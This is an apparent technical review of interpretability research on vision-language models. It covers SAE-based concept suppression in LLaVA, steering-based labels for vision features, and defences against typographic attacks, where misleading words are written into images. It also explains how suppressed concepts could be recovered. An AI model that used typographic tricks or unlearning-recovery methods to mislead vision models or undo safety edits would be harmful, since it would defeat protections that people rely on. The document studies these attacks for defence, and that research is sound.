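These tests are closer to ordinary use than the earlier ones on blank images. They use 3,000 photographs, and the model writes full descriptions as well as short answers. They also measure damage to related and unrelated concepts separately, which is useful because suppressing the concept of cats is more likely to affect tigers than violins.

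Abstract concepts are harder to suppress cleanly than objects. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because objects have more independent and localised representations. In the supplement, they report adding 200 images for each colour, emotion and material to the training data. This raised the scores by about one point, and they concluded that training data does not explain the gap. But the 6,000 extra images are less than half a percent of ImageNet's 1.28 million, so the test is weak evidence about what an SAE trained mainly on such images could do.

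### No row for the unedited model

The preprint gives no scores for unedited LLaVA or Llama, so it is unclear how much of the suppression is due to SAUCE. Even without an edit, LLaVA might call a bulbul "a bird", and a strict judge may count the bulbul as forgotten. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, report an object recall of 0.78 for LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions before their intervention, so the captions left out about a fifth of the objects. Their photographs come from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many small objects, so LLaVA should omit ImageNet's more prominent objects less often.

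The retention scores have the same problem. If unedited LLaVA recognises 92% of the other objects, an in-domain score of 90.6% would mean the edit did almost no damage. The MME score is even harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues report it as a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of.

Some of the suppression could also come from general damage to the model's abilities. Gradient ascent, the crudest of the four weight-changing methods, scored 59.1% and 60.0% on suppressing concrete concepts in LLaVA, but its retention and MME scores were between 53% and 60%. A model can evidently "forget" a concept in more than half of cases by getting worse overall. SAUCE's retention was much higher, which rules out general damage as the main explanation for its results.

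The preprint also lacks three controls: a run on unedited reconstructions, a run that scales random features as active as the chosen ones, and a comparison with difference-in-means, which needs two sets of images that Li and colleagues already had.

The supplement adds none of the three, but its comparison of different multipliers is a partial substitute. These are the scores for objects on LLaVA:

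| Multiplier | Omitted from description | Not recognised when asked | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 73.45% | 71.98% | 93.45% | 94.38% |
| −0.5 | 89.43% | 93.57% | 92.34% | 93.93% |
| −0.7 | 90.92% | 94.66% | 87.46% | 89.88% |

All three settings use the same reconstruction, so the differences come from the edit. Going from −0.2 to −0.5 raises suppression by 16 and almost 22 points and lowers in-domain retention by about one point. This is the best evidence in either version that the chosen features have a specific effect on the chosen concepts. Going to −0.7 adds little suppression and lowers retention by four to five points.

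The table also shows how much the comparison with other methods depends on the multiplier. At −0.2, SAUCE suppresses objects no better than preference optimisation suppresses concrete concepts overall. The supplement justifies −0.5 by the balance in these scores, but the colour scores are also used in the main results. The supplement lists only one configuration for each rival method. Part of SAUCE's lead may therefore come from better tuning.

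### A cat in place of the bird

In one of the preprint's examples, LLaVA originally describes a photograph of a small bird with a red head on a tree branch. With "bird" suppressed, it describes a large red and black cat on a surface with a few leaves around it. Li and colleagues present this as precise unlearning because other content survives. But the new description also changes the branch to a surface and the small animal to a large one, and it reports a cat that is not in the picture.

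Suppressing "green" for the same photograph changes the tree to yellow in the model's description, and the red-headed bird to brown and white. In the description of another picture, a volleyball player becomes a woman holding a tennis ball on a tennis court. Suppressing "happy" produces a description of her near a volleyball net, possibly tired after playing.

Each of these counts as a success on both suppression measures, which check only that the concept is absent from the description. An invented substitute may be acceptable for hiding a private detail, but an omission would be better for someone who relies on the description to know what is in the picture. The preprint also has a more cautious example, in which a fish becomes "a large odd-shaped object". It would be useful to also measure the share of descriptions that mention something absent from the image.

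Damage to neighbouring concepts is a known problem in image generators too. *Erasing More than Intended* (Amara et al., 2025) tested the removal of more than 100 concepts and found that it also suppressed untargeted concepts. The retention scores in SAUCE probably understate such effects because they cover only the concepts on Li and colleagues' list and would miss a change such as "branch" becoming "surface".

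### Other models, several concepts and attempts at recovery

Li and colleagues inserted the SAE from LLaVA-1.5-7B into two other models. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-13B, uses the same vision encoder with a larger language model. Suppression remained high, at 84.3% and 89.0%. Cross-domain retention fell from 93.7% to 88.2%, while in-domain retention and MME rose slightly. So the edit works on a language model that wasn't used to train the SAE or choose the features.

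The transfer to LLaVA-1.6-7B failed. Suppression was 59.0% and 63.2%, retention was about 50%, and MME was 40.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's higher image resolution. Another likely cause is that training changed the encoder's weights, as the LLaVA 1.6 configuration file suggests, so the SAE would no longer fit the encoder's vectors.

Suppressing several concepts at once did little extra harm. For abstract concepts, the average of the two retention scores and MME declined as the number of concepts grew, but by no more than 5%.

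The SAUCE paper tested robustness by translating the questions into Chinese and compressing the models to 4-bit precision, both of which can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge. Discriminative unlearning accuracy fell by 5% for SAUCE and by more than 10% for KL minimisation and preference optimisation. Compression is a hard test for methods that make small weight changes, because rounding can undo them, but SAUCE makes no such changes. A more relevant attack would be to switch off the SAE, which anyone with the model's files can do. This completely restores the original model.

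LLaVA's vision encoder never receives the question, so translating the question into Chinese leaves the edited image vectors unchanged. If Chinese questions bring back some recognition of the concept, those vectors must still contain information about it. The drop is small, however, and LLaVA may just answer less reliably in Chinese.

### Why omission is not erasure

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it deletion when a class's representation is gone from every layer, and suppression when intermediate layers still encode it but it no longer shows in the output. SAUCE's measures use only the output, so they can't distinguish the two.

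The edit seems to suppress a concept without erasing it. Multiplying by −0.5 turns an activation of 4 into −2 and leaves 0 at 0, so the edited value still separates patches with a bird from patches without one. A program that knew the feature's direction could find the bird by looking for negative values. Setting the feature to zero would remove this trace, but would probably hide the concept less well. Multiplying by −0.2 already removes the feature's original activation, yet LLaVA still recognises the object in 28% of direct questions. The further suppression at −0.5 must come from making the activation more negative, which may cancel evidence of the object in other features.

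Jang and colleagues show how misleading output measures can be. They applied 12 unlearning methods to a vision transformer that classifies images, then used an SAE to restore the forgotten class's features at one of three layers. With eight of the methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% on both datasets, often from zero. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout only with a method that resets whole layers.

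Their test is generous to restoration, though. The restored feature is

unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value),

which overshoots the original, and the original value comes from running the same image through the model before unlearning. The test therefore supplies much of the missing information itself. It shows that the later layers can still turn the feature into the class, which is weaker than showing that the unlearned model still detects the class on its own.

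Training a simple classifier on SAUCE's edited patch tokens would directly test whether they still reveal which images contain the concept. Asking Vicuna indirect questions, such as whether the animal has feathers, would test whether it can still use any remaining information about the concept. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar leak in models that write out their reasoning, where the intermediate steps can reveal information that the final answer omits.

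Vicuna also keeps everything it learned about birds from text, and the encoder's earlier layers process the bird as before. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to suppress output, and SAUCE is the second kind. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning" and should reserve it for methods judged against a model retrained without the data in question. It recommends "multimodal suppression" for work that blocks a visual concept without that comparison.

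### Later work on negative multipliers

No one appears to have published an independent replication of SAUCE. The closest tests of its approach are on image generators. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined methods that use the same selection score and negative multipliers. They found that the features locate objects well but work poorly for removing them. When they tried to erase horses, weak multipliers left traces of the animal, and strong ones severely distorted the images because the edited vectors no longer resembled those the generator normally computes.

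Part of the difficulty may be choosing how many features to edit. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains an SAE with labels to assign each concept one feature, which leaves only the multiplier to tune. But *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) argues that using a single feature can be too restrictive when several features together represent a concept's finer meanings. The same objection applies to SAUCE, which edits one feature per object.

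Cassano and colleagues instead use the feature only to find the patches that contain the object, then replace each with a random patch from elsewhere in the same image. On a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles, this scored up to 95.33% on average, 3.82% better than the best earlier SAE method for removing objects.

In LLaVA, the equivalent would be to replace the patches that show a bird with patches of sky or leaves from the same photograph. Each replacement would be a vector that the encoder had produced, and there would be no negative activation where the bird had been. However, attention may already have copied information about the bird into neighbouring patches. To deal with this in image generators, Cassano and colleagues can also replace patches around the object, but this overwrites more of the scene.

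## Asking the language model to describe a steered feature

To judge a steered answer, an experimenter needs to know what the feature represents. Pach and colleagues named each feature from the images that activate it most, and Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect labels. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) instead steer a feature while the model processes a white image, ask the language model to describe what it sees, and use the answer as the feature's label.

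They do this with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two open multimodal models whose vision encoders are not OpenAI's CLIP. They therefore also test whether the effect extends beyond CLIP and LLaVA, which most of the evidence so far comes from.

### SigLIP and InternViT

Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP with about 400 million parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it was trained with a variation of CLIP's loss and kept frozen while the language models were trained. The encoder splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 then averages the patch tokens in blocks of 16, and a linear projector passes the resulting 256 vectors to the language model.

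InternVL3-14B uses the vision encoder InternViT-300M, which has less in common with CLIP. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that the encoder's developers first trained it to imitate a larger vision encoder, then refined it on next-token prediction, the task of predicting text piece by piece. *InternVL3* (2025) pairs the encoder with the language model Qwen2.5-14B, which receives 256 vectors for each image tile of 448 by 448 pixels.

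The edit also happens earlier than in the LLaVA experiments, where it came just before the projector. Ferrando and colleagues trained one SAE on a middle layer of each encoder and another three quarters of the way through Gemma 3's encoder. With the middle-layer SAEs, about half of the encoder still processes the edited vectors before the language model receives them.

All three are TopK SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on ImageNet, with 25 features active per patch.

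### Three ways to label a feature

To label a feature by steering, Ferrando and colleagues add its decoder direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the encoder's original vector at every position, so reconstruction error does not affect the output. In the prompt, they tell the model that the image highlights a visual or semantic element and ask it to describe that element in one sentence, preferring general interpretations. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

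The idea comes from work on text-only models. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked a language model "What does X mean?" and replaced the internal vector for X with a feature's direction.

To label a feature without steering, Ferrando and colleagues find the five images with the highest average activation for it and ask the same multimodal model what the images have in common. They prepare the images either as "masks", which cover every patch where the feature is inactive, or as "heatmaps", which leave the whole scene visible and tint the active patches green.

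The combined method shows the model these five images and adds the feature's direction to their vectors at the same time.

Unlike CLIP-Dissect, these methods don't need a word list, so a label can be a description such as "Long, receding perspective created by converging lines", the steering label for one SigLIP feature.

### Four measures of a label

Ferrando and colleagues score each label in four ways:

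- **Overlap with segmentation masks.** A segmentation model, SAM 2, marks the parts of an image that fit the label. The score is the area shared by this region and the feature's active patches, divided by the area that either covers. The images are the feature's top five in a separate test set.
- **CLIP similarity.** CLIP compares the label with the same test images, after everything outside the feature's active patches has been hidden.
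- **Activation on synthetic images.** Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws pictures from the label, and the score is the feature's average activation on them.
- **AUROC.** This is the probability that a synthetic picture activates the feature more than a randomly chosen ImageNet photograph does. A perfect label would score 1, and chance is 0.5.

All four measure whether the label describes the images that activate the feature, not whether it describes the feature's effect on text. For the golden retriever feature in LLaVA, the label "a dog" would describe the effect accurately but score badly, because most synthetic pictures of dogs would show other breeds. Such labels are more likely because the prompt favors general interpretations.

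### Results on both encoders

| Source of label | AUROC, Gemma 3 middle layer | AUROC, Gemma 3 later layer | AUROC, InternVL3 | Overlap, Gemma 3 middle layer | Overlap, Gemma 3 later layer | Overlap, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 | 0.211 | 0.204 | 0.220 |
| Top images, masks | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 | 0.198 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
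| Both, masks | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.228 |
| Both, heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.203 |

Steering alone has the lowest AUROC in every column, but its overlap matches or comes close to that of the top images, and in Gemma 3's later layer it has the highest overlap. It achieves this overlap without using any examples of what activates the feature.

The combined method has a clearer advantage in activation on synthetic images. In Gemma 3's middle layer, activation is 0.324 for steering, 0.330 to 0.364 for top images and 0.461 to 0.505 for both together. For InternVL3, the corresponding figures are 0.141, 0.183 to 0.187 and 0.252 to 0.254. CLIP similarity differs little between the methods, with every average between 0.182 and 0.199.

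The combined method has the best AUROC and synthetic activation scores across models and layers. The paper says it is best on all other measures too, but in Gemma 3's later layer, steering alone scores higher on overlap. With heatmaps, top images alone also score slightly higher there on overlap and CLIP similarity.

Steering is also useful for checking the other labels. Ferrando and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each feature's steering label and top-image label were. With both encoders, the more similar the two labels were, the better the top-image label scored on AUROC and synthetic activation. Agreement between the labels is a useful filter even though some features are probably easy to label by any method.

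### Random vectors and swapped directions

The language model has to write something, and the prompt presupposes that there is an element to describe. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the prompt and a blank image without steering, the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions described white space. But the 27-billion-parameter version, which wrote the labels for the main results, described a stylized bird in flight.

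Two controls test whether steering labels are more than guesses of this kind. Both cover 1,000 features from Gemma 3's middle layer, with the 27-billion-parameter model writing the descriptions:

1. Ferrando and colleagues replace the feature's direction with a random vector of the same length.
2. They replace it with the direction of another, randomly chosen feature.

In both cases they score the description against the original feature.

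| Source of label | AUROC | Synthetic activation | Overlap | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the feature's own direction | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's direction | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.138 | 0.161 |
| Top images, masks | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.206 | 0.190 |
| Both, masks | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.209 | 0.193 |

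The random vectors scored worse than the features, so a large push is not enough to produce a suitable description. The prompt alone is not enough either, because all three kinds of steering used the same prompt and white image but scored differently. The swapped directions show that a label fits its own feature far better than it fits another one, so steering with SAE features does not simply yield descriptions of common ImageNet content that fit most features reasonably well.

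The controls also show why answers should be scored on how well they fit the steered feature, and not just on whether they name a concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language-model study, found that random directions mostly had no consistent effect, but some evoked a concept, such as "burdens". An experimenter who only checked whether steering produced a recognisable concept would have counted these as successes.

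Ferrando and colleagues describe the controls' AUROC as close to 0.5, but both values are clearly below it. This is probably because the test compares synthetic pictures with real photographs, and an SAE trained on ImageNet photographs may respond less to synthetic ones. An unrelated label then scores about 0.44, which is a better baseline for this test than 0.5 and makes steering's result somewhat stronger than it looks.

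CLIP similarity performs poorly in the comparison. Real steering scores only 0.007 higher than random vectors, so the 0.004 gap between steering and top images is hard to interpret. Random vectors also score higher than swapped directions, perhaps because they produce vague descriptions that fit many images a little. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) object to CLIP similarity more generally because a high score doesn't guarantee that a label captures what the feature means. They instead ask a multimodal model to use the label to predict which new images activate the feature.

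The LLaVA experiments lacked these random-direction controls, which provide the strongest evidence so far that a feature's direction has a specific effect on text. However, Ferrando and colleagues ran them on only one encoder and one layer, so for InternVL3 there is only the main result. They also ran them only for steering on a white image, so the combined method's lead over top images could in principle come from any disturbance that makes the model describe the pictures differently. Adding a random vector or another feature's direction to the same five images would show whether it does.

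### Larger language models give better labels

Gemma 3's versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters share one frozen vision encoder and differ only in the parts after it. The same SAE therefore works for all three, and the same edit produces the same vectors at the encoder's output.

AUROC and synthetic activation for steering labels rose from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 12-billion, and again to the 27-billion. Overlap and CLIP similarity also tended to rise. The encoder's output was the same for all three versions, so at least some of the smaller models' bad labels must be due to how they process or describe the edited vectors.

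If LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version fails to name a steered feature, a larger language model might name it with the same edit. Steerability scores may therefore depend on the language model, and Kulkarni and colleagues' "neither" group might shrink with a different one.

Two things could inflate the trend. First, the largest model described a bird in an empty picture, so it may be more likely to name something when the signal is weak, while a smaller model reports a white background and gets no credit. The controls show that the largest model's guesses alone score badly, but there are no such controls for the smaller models. Second, Ferrando and colleagues don't specify whether they chose a separate steering strength for each model. If they chose it using the largest model, it may not have suited the smaller ones.

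### When a label for branches becomes a label for birds

Top images can mislead when they also show things that commonly appear alongside what the feature responds to. In one of the paper's examples, the top-image label is "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but the steering label describes a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The feature responds to the branches, and the top-image label mentions a bird because ImageNet has many photographs of birds on branches. Ferrando and colleagues call this error contextual bias. The combined method gives "Flowering tree branch".

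To measure the bias, they took the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap score between steering and top images, and had Gemma 3 sort the labels into backgrounds, animals and other things. They then counted the features whose steering label was a background but whose other label was an animal:

| Label changed from background to animal | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top images, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 125 (41.7%) |
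| Both, heatmaps | 116 (38.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |
| Top images, masks | 23 (7.7%) | 19 (6.3%) |
| Both, masks | 12 (4.0%) | 13 (4.3%) |

The paper gives 47.7% for the 125 Gemma 3 features and repeats that figure in the text, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%. Steering's count is zero by definition, because only features that steering labels as backgrounds can be counted.

These percentages don't estimate how common the bias is, because Ferrando and colleagues picked the 300 features on which the two methods disagreed most. Those features are about 4% of the ones that ever activate in Gemma 3's SAE. Within this selection the evidence for the bias is good, since the overlap score shows that the features activate on the parts of the image that the steering label names.

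Masking the inactive patches removes most of the bias, even without steering. Adding steering to the heatmaps helps much less, reducing the number of affected features by only eight or nine. Masking is therefore the better first step for avoiding labels for the wrong object.

But masks lower AUROC, from 0.791 to 0.723 for Gemma 3's middle layer. Part of the reason may be that AUROC can't detect contextual bias. If the label for a branch feature is "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", Stable Diffusion draws the branch as well as the bird and the feature activates, so the label scores well even though it names the wrong object. Overlap penalises this mistake, because SAM 2 marks the bird while the feature is active on the branch. In all three SAEs, heatmaps do better than masks on AUROC and worse on overlap, which fits this explanation. So steering may score lower on AUROC partly because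 its labels leave out context, which may not belong in them.

Other work confirms that the most strongly activating images are a risky basis for labels. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for weak staining in tissue samples, which may activate most on empty slides. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show in *From Activation to Intervention* that including images with low activation helps. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra two similar photographs and asked which one activated a feature more. On a dataset of North American birds, it was right for 66.3% of pairs when shown only the top images as a guide, and for 73.0% when also shown images with low activation.

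### Why steering alone labels many features poorly

Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of the three labels for each feature and kept about 5,000 of the 7,690 active features in Gemma 3's middle layer. The rest had no label that met their minimum scores for overlap and synthetic activation. The combined method supplied the best label most often, while steering and top images did so about equally often. Steering did better here than its average AUROC would suggest, probably because it works well for some features and fails badly for others.

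The steering strength may be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues selected α on a validation set of 500 features, apparently as one value for all. Features may need different strengths, so a single value would have the same drawback as Kulkarni and colleagues' fixed clamp of 50. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the choice of scale significantly affects explanation quality in language models. A simple remedy would be to write a label at each of several strengths and keep the one with the highest synthetic activation, though this requires more runs per feature.

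Some features may also depend on other features being active. A feature for the spacing of stripes, for example, has nothing to modify in a white image. The combined method supplies these other features by adding the direction to photographs that already activate the feature, and its higher scores fit this explanation. But the photographs also show the language model what the concept looks like, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the other features. One could instead add the direction to photographs of striped and plain objects that don't activate the feature, and ask the language model what changed.

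Other concepts are hard to put into words. Gu and colleagues ran their test of photograph pairs with a written description in place of the images. GPT-5.6-Terra then chose correctly in 71% to 74% of cases on ImageNet, but only 59% to 63% on birds and cars, where features capture finer differences. Guessing would give 50%. The descriptions came from top images, so a one-sentence label loses much of what a feature responds to even when it isn't produced by steering.

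Finally, a direction in the middle of the encoder may affect later computations there without changing the final patch tokens in a way that influences the language model's text. Something similar happens inside language models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that match the input well from features that change the output, and finds that steering with the first kind often does little. Choosing features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times better on AxBench.

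The later-layer SAE gives some support to this explanation. Moving from the middle of Gemma 3's encoder to three quarters of its depth raised the AUROC of steering labels by 0.098, compared with 0.059 to 0.066 for labels from top images. Later features are evidently easier to label by either method, but steering gained more, as one would expect if the layers between the edit and the language model weaken the edit. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only two depths of one encoder. A direct test would follow the same edit through the encoder and measure how much of it remains in the 256 vectors that the language model receives. If as much remained for the badly labelled features as for the others, the problem would lie in the language model or in the wording of the label.

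## Stopping written words in an image from misleading the model

If someone adds the word "goose" to a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a goose. This is called a typographic attack. CLIP learned to read words in images as well as recognise objects, and the two abilities can conflict.

The attack is a good test for steering because every attacked image has a known right answer (the object) and a known wrong one (the word). A program can count how often each is chosen, first in CLIP's classifications and then in a multimodal language model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to name a feature or ask another model to judge whether a description mentions an object.

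### Suppressing text features in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested this defence on the last layer of ViT-B/32, as the third of their suppression tasks. They select features much as they did for blond hair, this time comparing ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a copy that has a misleading word on every image. In a new step, they then add every feature whose direction has a cosine similarity above λ with that of any feature that passed the threshold τ.

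With τ = 1 and λ = 0.2, this selects 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1%. Two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 means the added features overlap with the original selection.

The comparison method is Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), which trains one extra token and puts it before the class name in CLIP's text prompt. The test sets are RTA-100 (1,000 images), PAINT (110) and a set of about 180 photographs that later papers call Disentangling. Many of the images show everyday objects with a misleading word on a sticky note.

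| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing the features helps on all three sets but lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues say the method beats the previous best on PAINT, but its one-point lead on 110 images amounts to about one image. The 25-point gain on Disentangling is much better evidence that the features carry written words. The table has no row for equally active random features, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on which features were selected.

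Neither defence would work on LLaVA without changes. Defense-Prefix changes the input to CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't contain. The SAE edit changes CLIP's vision encoder, which LLaVA does use, but probably after the second-to-last layer, where LLaVA takes its patch tokens.

### Dyslexify and the heads that read

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) edits CLIP's attention heads without using an SAE. Each attention step runs several heads in parallel. Each head separately determines how much each token takes from the others, and adds its own update to that token.

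To find where CLIP processes written words, simple classifiers were trained on the CLS token after each layer, one to predict the object and another to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rises gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stays low in the early layers, jumps in the second half and ends above 99% in every model tested. Attention steps raise accuracy for the word and feed-forward networks tend to lower it, which suggests that certain attention heads add information about the word to the CLS token.

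Dyslexify uses 10,000 photographs with text along the bottom edge to find these heads. It scores each head by the share of the CLS token's attention to patches that falls on the text, then goes through the heads from the highest score down. It switches a head off if doing so improves accuracy on attacked images, and stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one point or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. A head that is switched off no longer adds anything to the CLS token, but it still updates the patch tokens.

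The table gives accuracy after the edit, with the change in brackets. The last column is from IIIT5K, a test in which CLIP gets an image containing a word and has to pick that word from a short list.

| Model | Heads off | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 68.3% (+12.0) | 85.0% (+31.1) | 72.7% (+14.5) | 25.0% (−30.5) |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 71.0% (+16.6) | 60.6% (+10.0) | 76.4% (+14.5) | 35.5% (−30.3) |
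| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 68.3% (+15.2) | 72.2% (+26.7) | 70.9% (+21.8) | 51.3% (−12.2) |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 62.0% (+12.0) | 67.2% (+9.4) | 71.8% (+16.4) | 51.4% (−13.7) |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 72.9% (+11.9) | 68.3% (+20.0) | 69.1% (+21.8) | 54.5% (−20.4) |

Accuracy on ordinary images mostly stays within one point of the original. The largest drop is 1.74 points, for ViT-L on photographs of aircraft. On ViT-L, Dyslexify does better than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and PAINT but far worse on Disentangling (60.6% versus 82.8%).

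A further experiment shows that the heads cause the error. Hufe and colleagues left them on but made the CLS token attend more to itself and less to the patches. The more it attended to itself, the less often the attack succeeded. For one picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

The defence makes CLIP worse at reading text. In the reading column, ViT-B picks the right word in about 56% of cases before the edit and 25% after it. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend these models only where misleading text is a greater risk than missed text. They give the example of a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, misleading labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

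Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each image and blurs whatever it finds. On attacked ImageNet-100 images, this gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify with all five models, by between 1.7 and 10.8 points, and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every new image, whereas Dyslexify edits the model once. But because the words are blurred before the image reaches the vision encoder, this defence should work equally well for a multimodal model.

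Hufe and colleagues did not test a multimodal model. They note that systems such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, so a word written in the image can still reach the language model through them.

### Finding the heads with random directions

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) test multimodal models in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who developed LLaVA.) Their method also switches off heads, but it chooses them differently and uses no trained SAE.

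For each head in the last fifth of the encoder's layers, they draw random directions, 16 for every dimension of the head's output. They then put words at the edges of unlabelled photographs and compute how much each patch contributes to each direction:

contribution of patch j = a_j × (v_j · u − o · u)

Here u is the random direction, a_j is the attention that the CLS token pays to patch j, v_j is the vector that the head takes from that patch, and o is the head's output, the attention-weighted sum of all these vectors. The contribution is positive if more attention to patch j would strengthen the output along u. Negative values count as zero. The head's score is

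score = (average over text patches) / (average over text patches + average over other patches),

again averaged over all directions and images. By default, the method selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. Scoring takes 1,280 images and less than a minute.

For random directions drawn this way, the average positive contribution of a patch is proportional to a_j × ‖v_j − o‖, which does not depend on u. With enough samples, the method therefore roughly selects heads that attend to text and take something from it that differs from their usual output. Liu and colleagues describe the sampling as a lottery in which some directions happen to line up with the concept of written text, but the score does not depend on such matches. This would explain why four runs with different random numbers on ViT-B/16 gave the same accuracies to a tenth of a point.

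The method makes CLIP's CLS token attend only to itself in the selected heads. Averaged over five models, accuracy rises from about 55% to 71.7% on RTA-100 and from about 51% to 78.7% on Disentangling. Dyslexify's published averages on these datasets are 68.5% and 70.7%, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images falls by about half a percentage point.

### The same idea in multimodal models

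This edit does not carry over to multimodal models, because many of their vision encoders have no CLS token and the language model reads all the patch tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' entire output to zero for every token. They also measure attention from the top left patch instead of the CLS token. This assumes that the patch stores information about the whole image, as unimportant patches in vision transformers sometimes do.

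The test is RIO-Bench, which Waseda and colleagues introduced in *Read or Ignore?* (2025). The model answers multiple-choice questions about objects in images that also contain a misleading word, at three levels of difficulty. The gains are in percentage points:

| Model | Average without the edit | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95% | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.97 |
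| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11% | +1.62 | +2.11 | +1.01 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 64.98% | +1.77 | +0.16 | +1.45 | +1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24% | +0.09 | +0.41 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07% | +0.06 | −0.28 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.35% | +1.74 | +1.52 | +1.92 | +1.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.24% | +2.36 | +1.10 | +1.14 | +1.53 |

These gains are small compared with the damage the attack does, although the paper's abstract calls them substantial. Gemma 3 12B answers about 95% of the questions correctly when the images contain no misleading word and 50% on the easy level of the attack. The edit recovers about a twentieth of the lost accuracy. In CLIP's ViT-H/14, the same selection method recovers roughly four fifths of the loss on attacked ImageNet images.

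The difference probably comes from where each model gets information about the word. In CLIP, this information can move from the patches to the CLS token only through attention heads, so disabling a few heads blocks most of it. A multimodal language model receives the patches that show the letters. Those patches contain information about the word whether or not any late head copies it elsewhere, and heads in earlier layers may already have combined the letters.

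On images without misleading words, the edit changes accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models can still read a road sign or a label on a medicine bottle after the edit, although RIO-Bench, judging by its full title, also covers text recognition.

### A sparse dictionary for each head

The same team (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also tried learned directions in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a vector from a later point in the network instead of reconstructing its input. Theirs takes the heads' outputs and predicts the update that the whole attention step adds to the residual stream. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to exactly one head.

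They use the features to choose heads in two ways. The first uses the score from the sampling method but replaces the random directions with the features' directions. The second uses the Clarity Score, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, much like Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score. Features for written text activate on images that have little else in common, so a head whose features have low Clarity Scores probably responds to written text. The Clarity Score needs no added text or labels.

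The scoring works only if a suitable model measures the similarity between images. Liu and colleagues scored the heads again on images that each carried one of five words. CLIP then rated images with the same word as similar, and for ViT-H/14 the scores no longer predicted which heads mattered. The scores still predicted this when the similarity came from DINOv2, which was not trained on language.

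After the selection, the dictionary plays no further part. The edit redirects the attention of whole heads, as in the sampling method, and does not suppress any single feature. These are the averages over five CLIP models:

| Method | RTA-100 | Attacked ImageNet-100 | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Dictionary, Clarity Score | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
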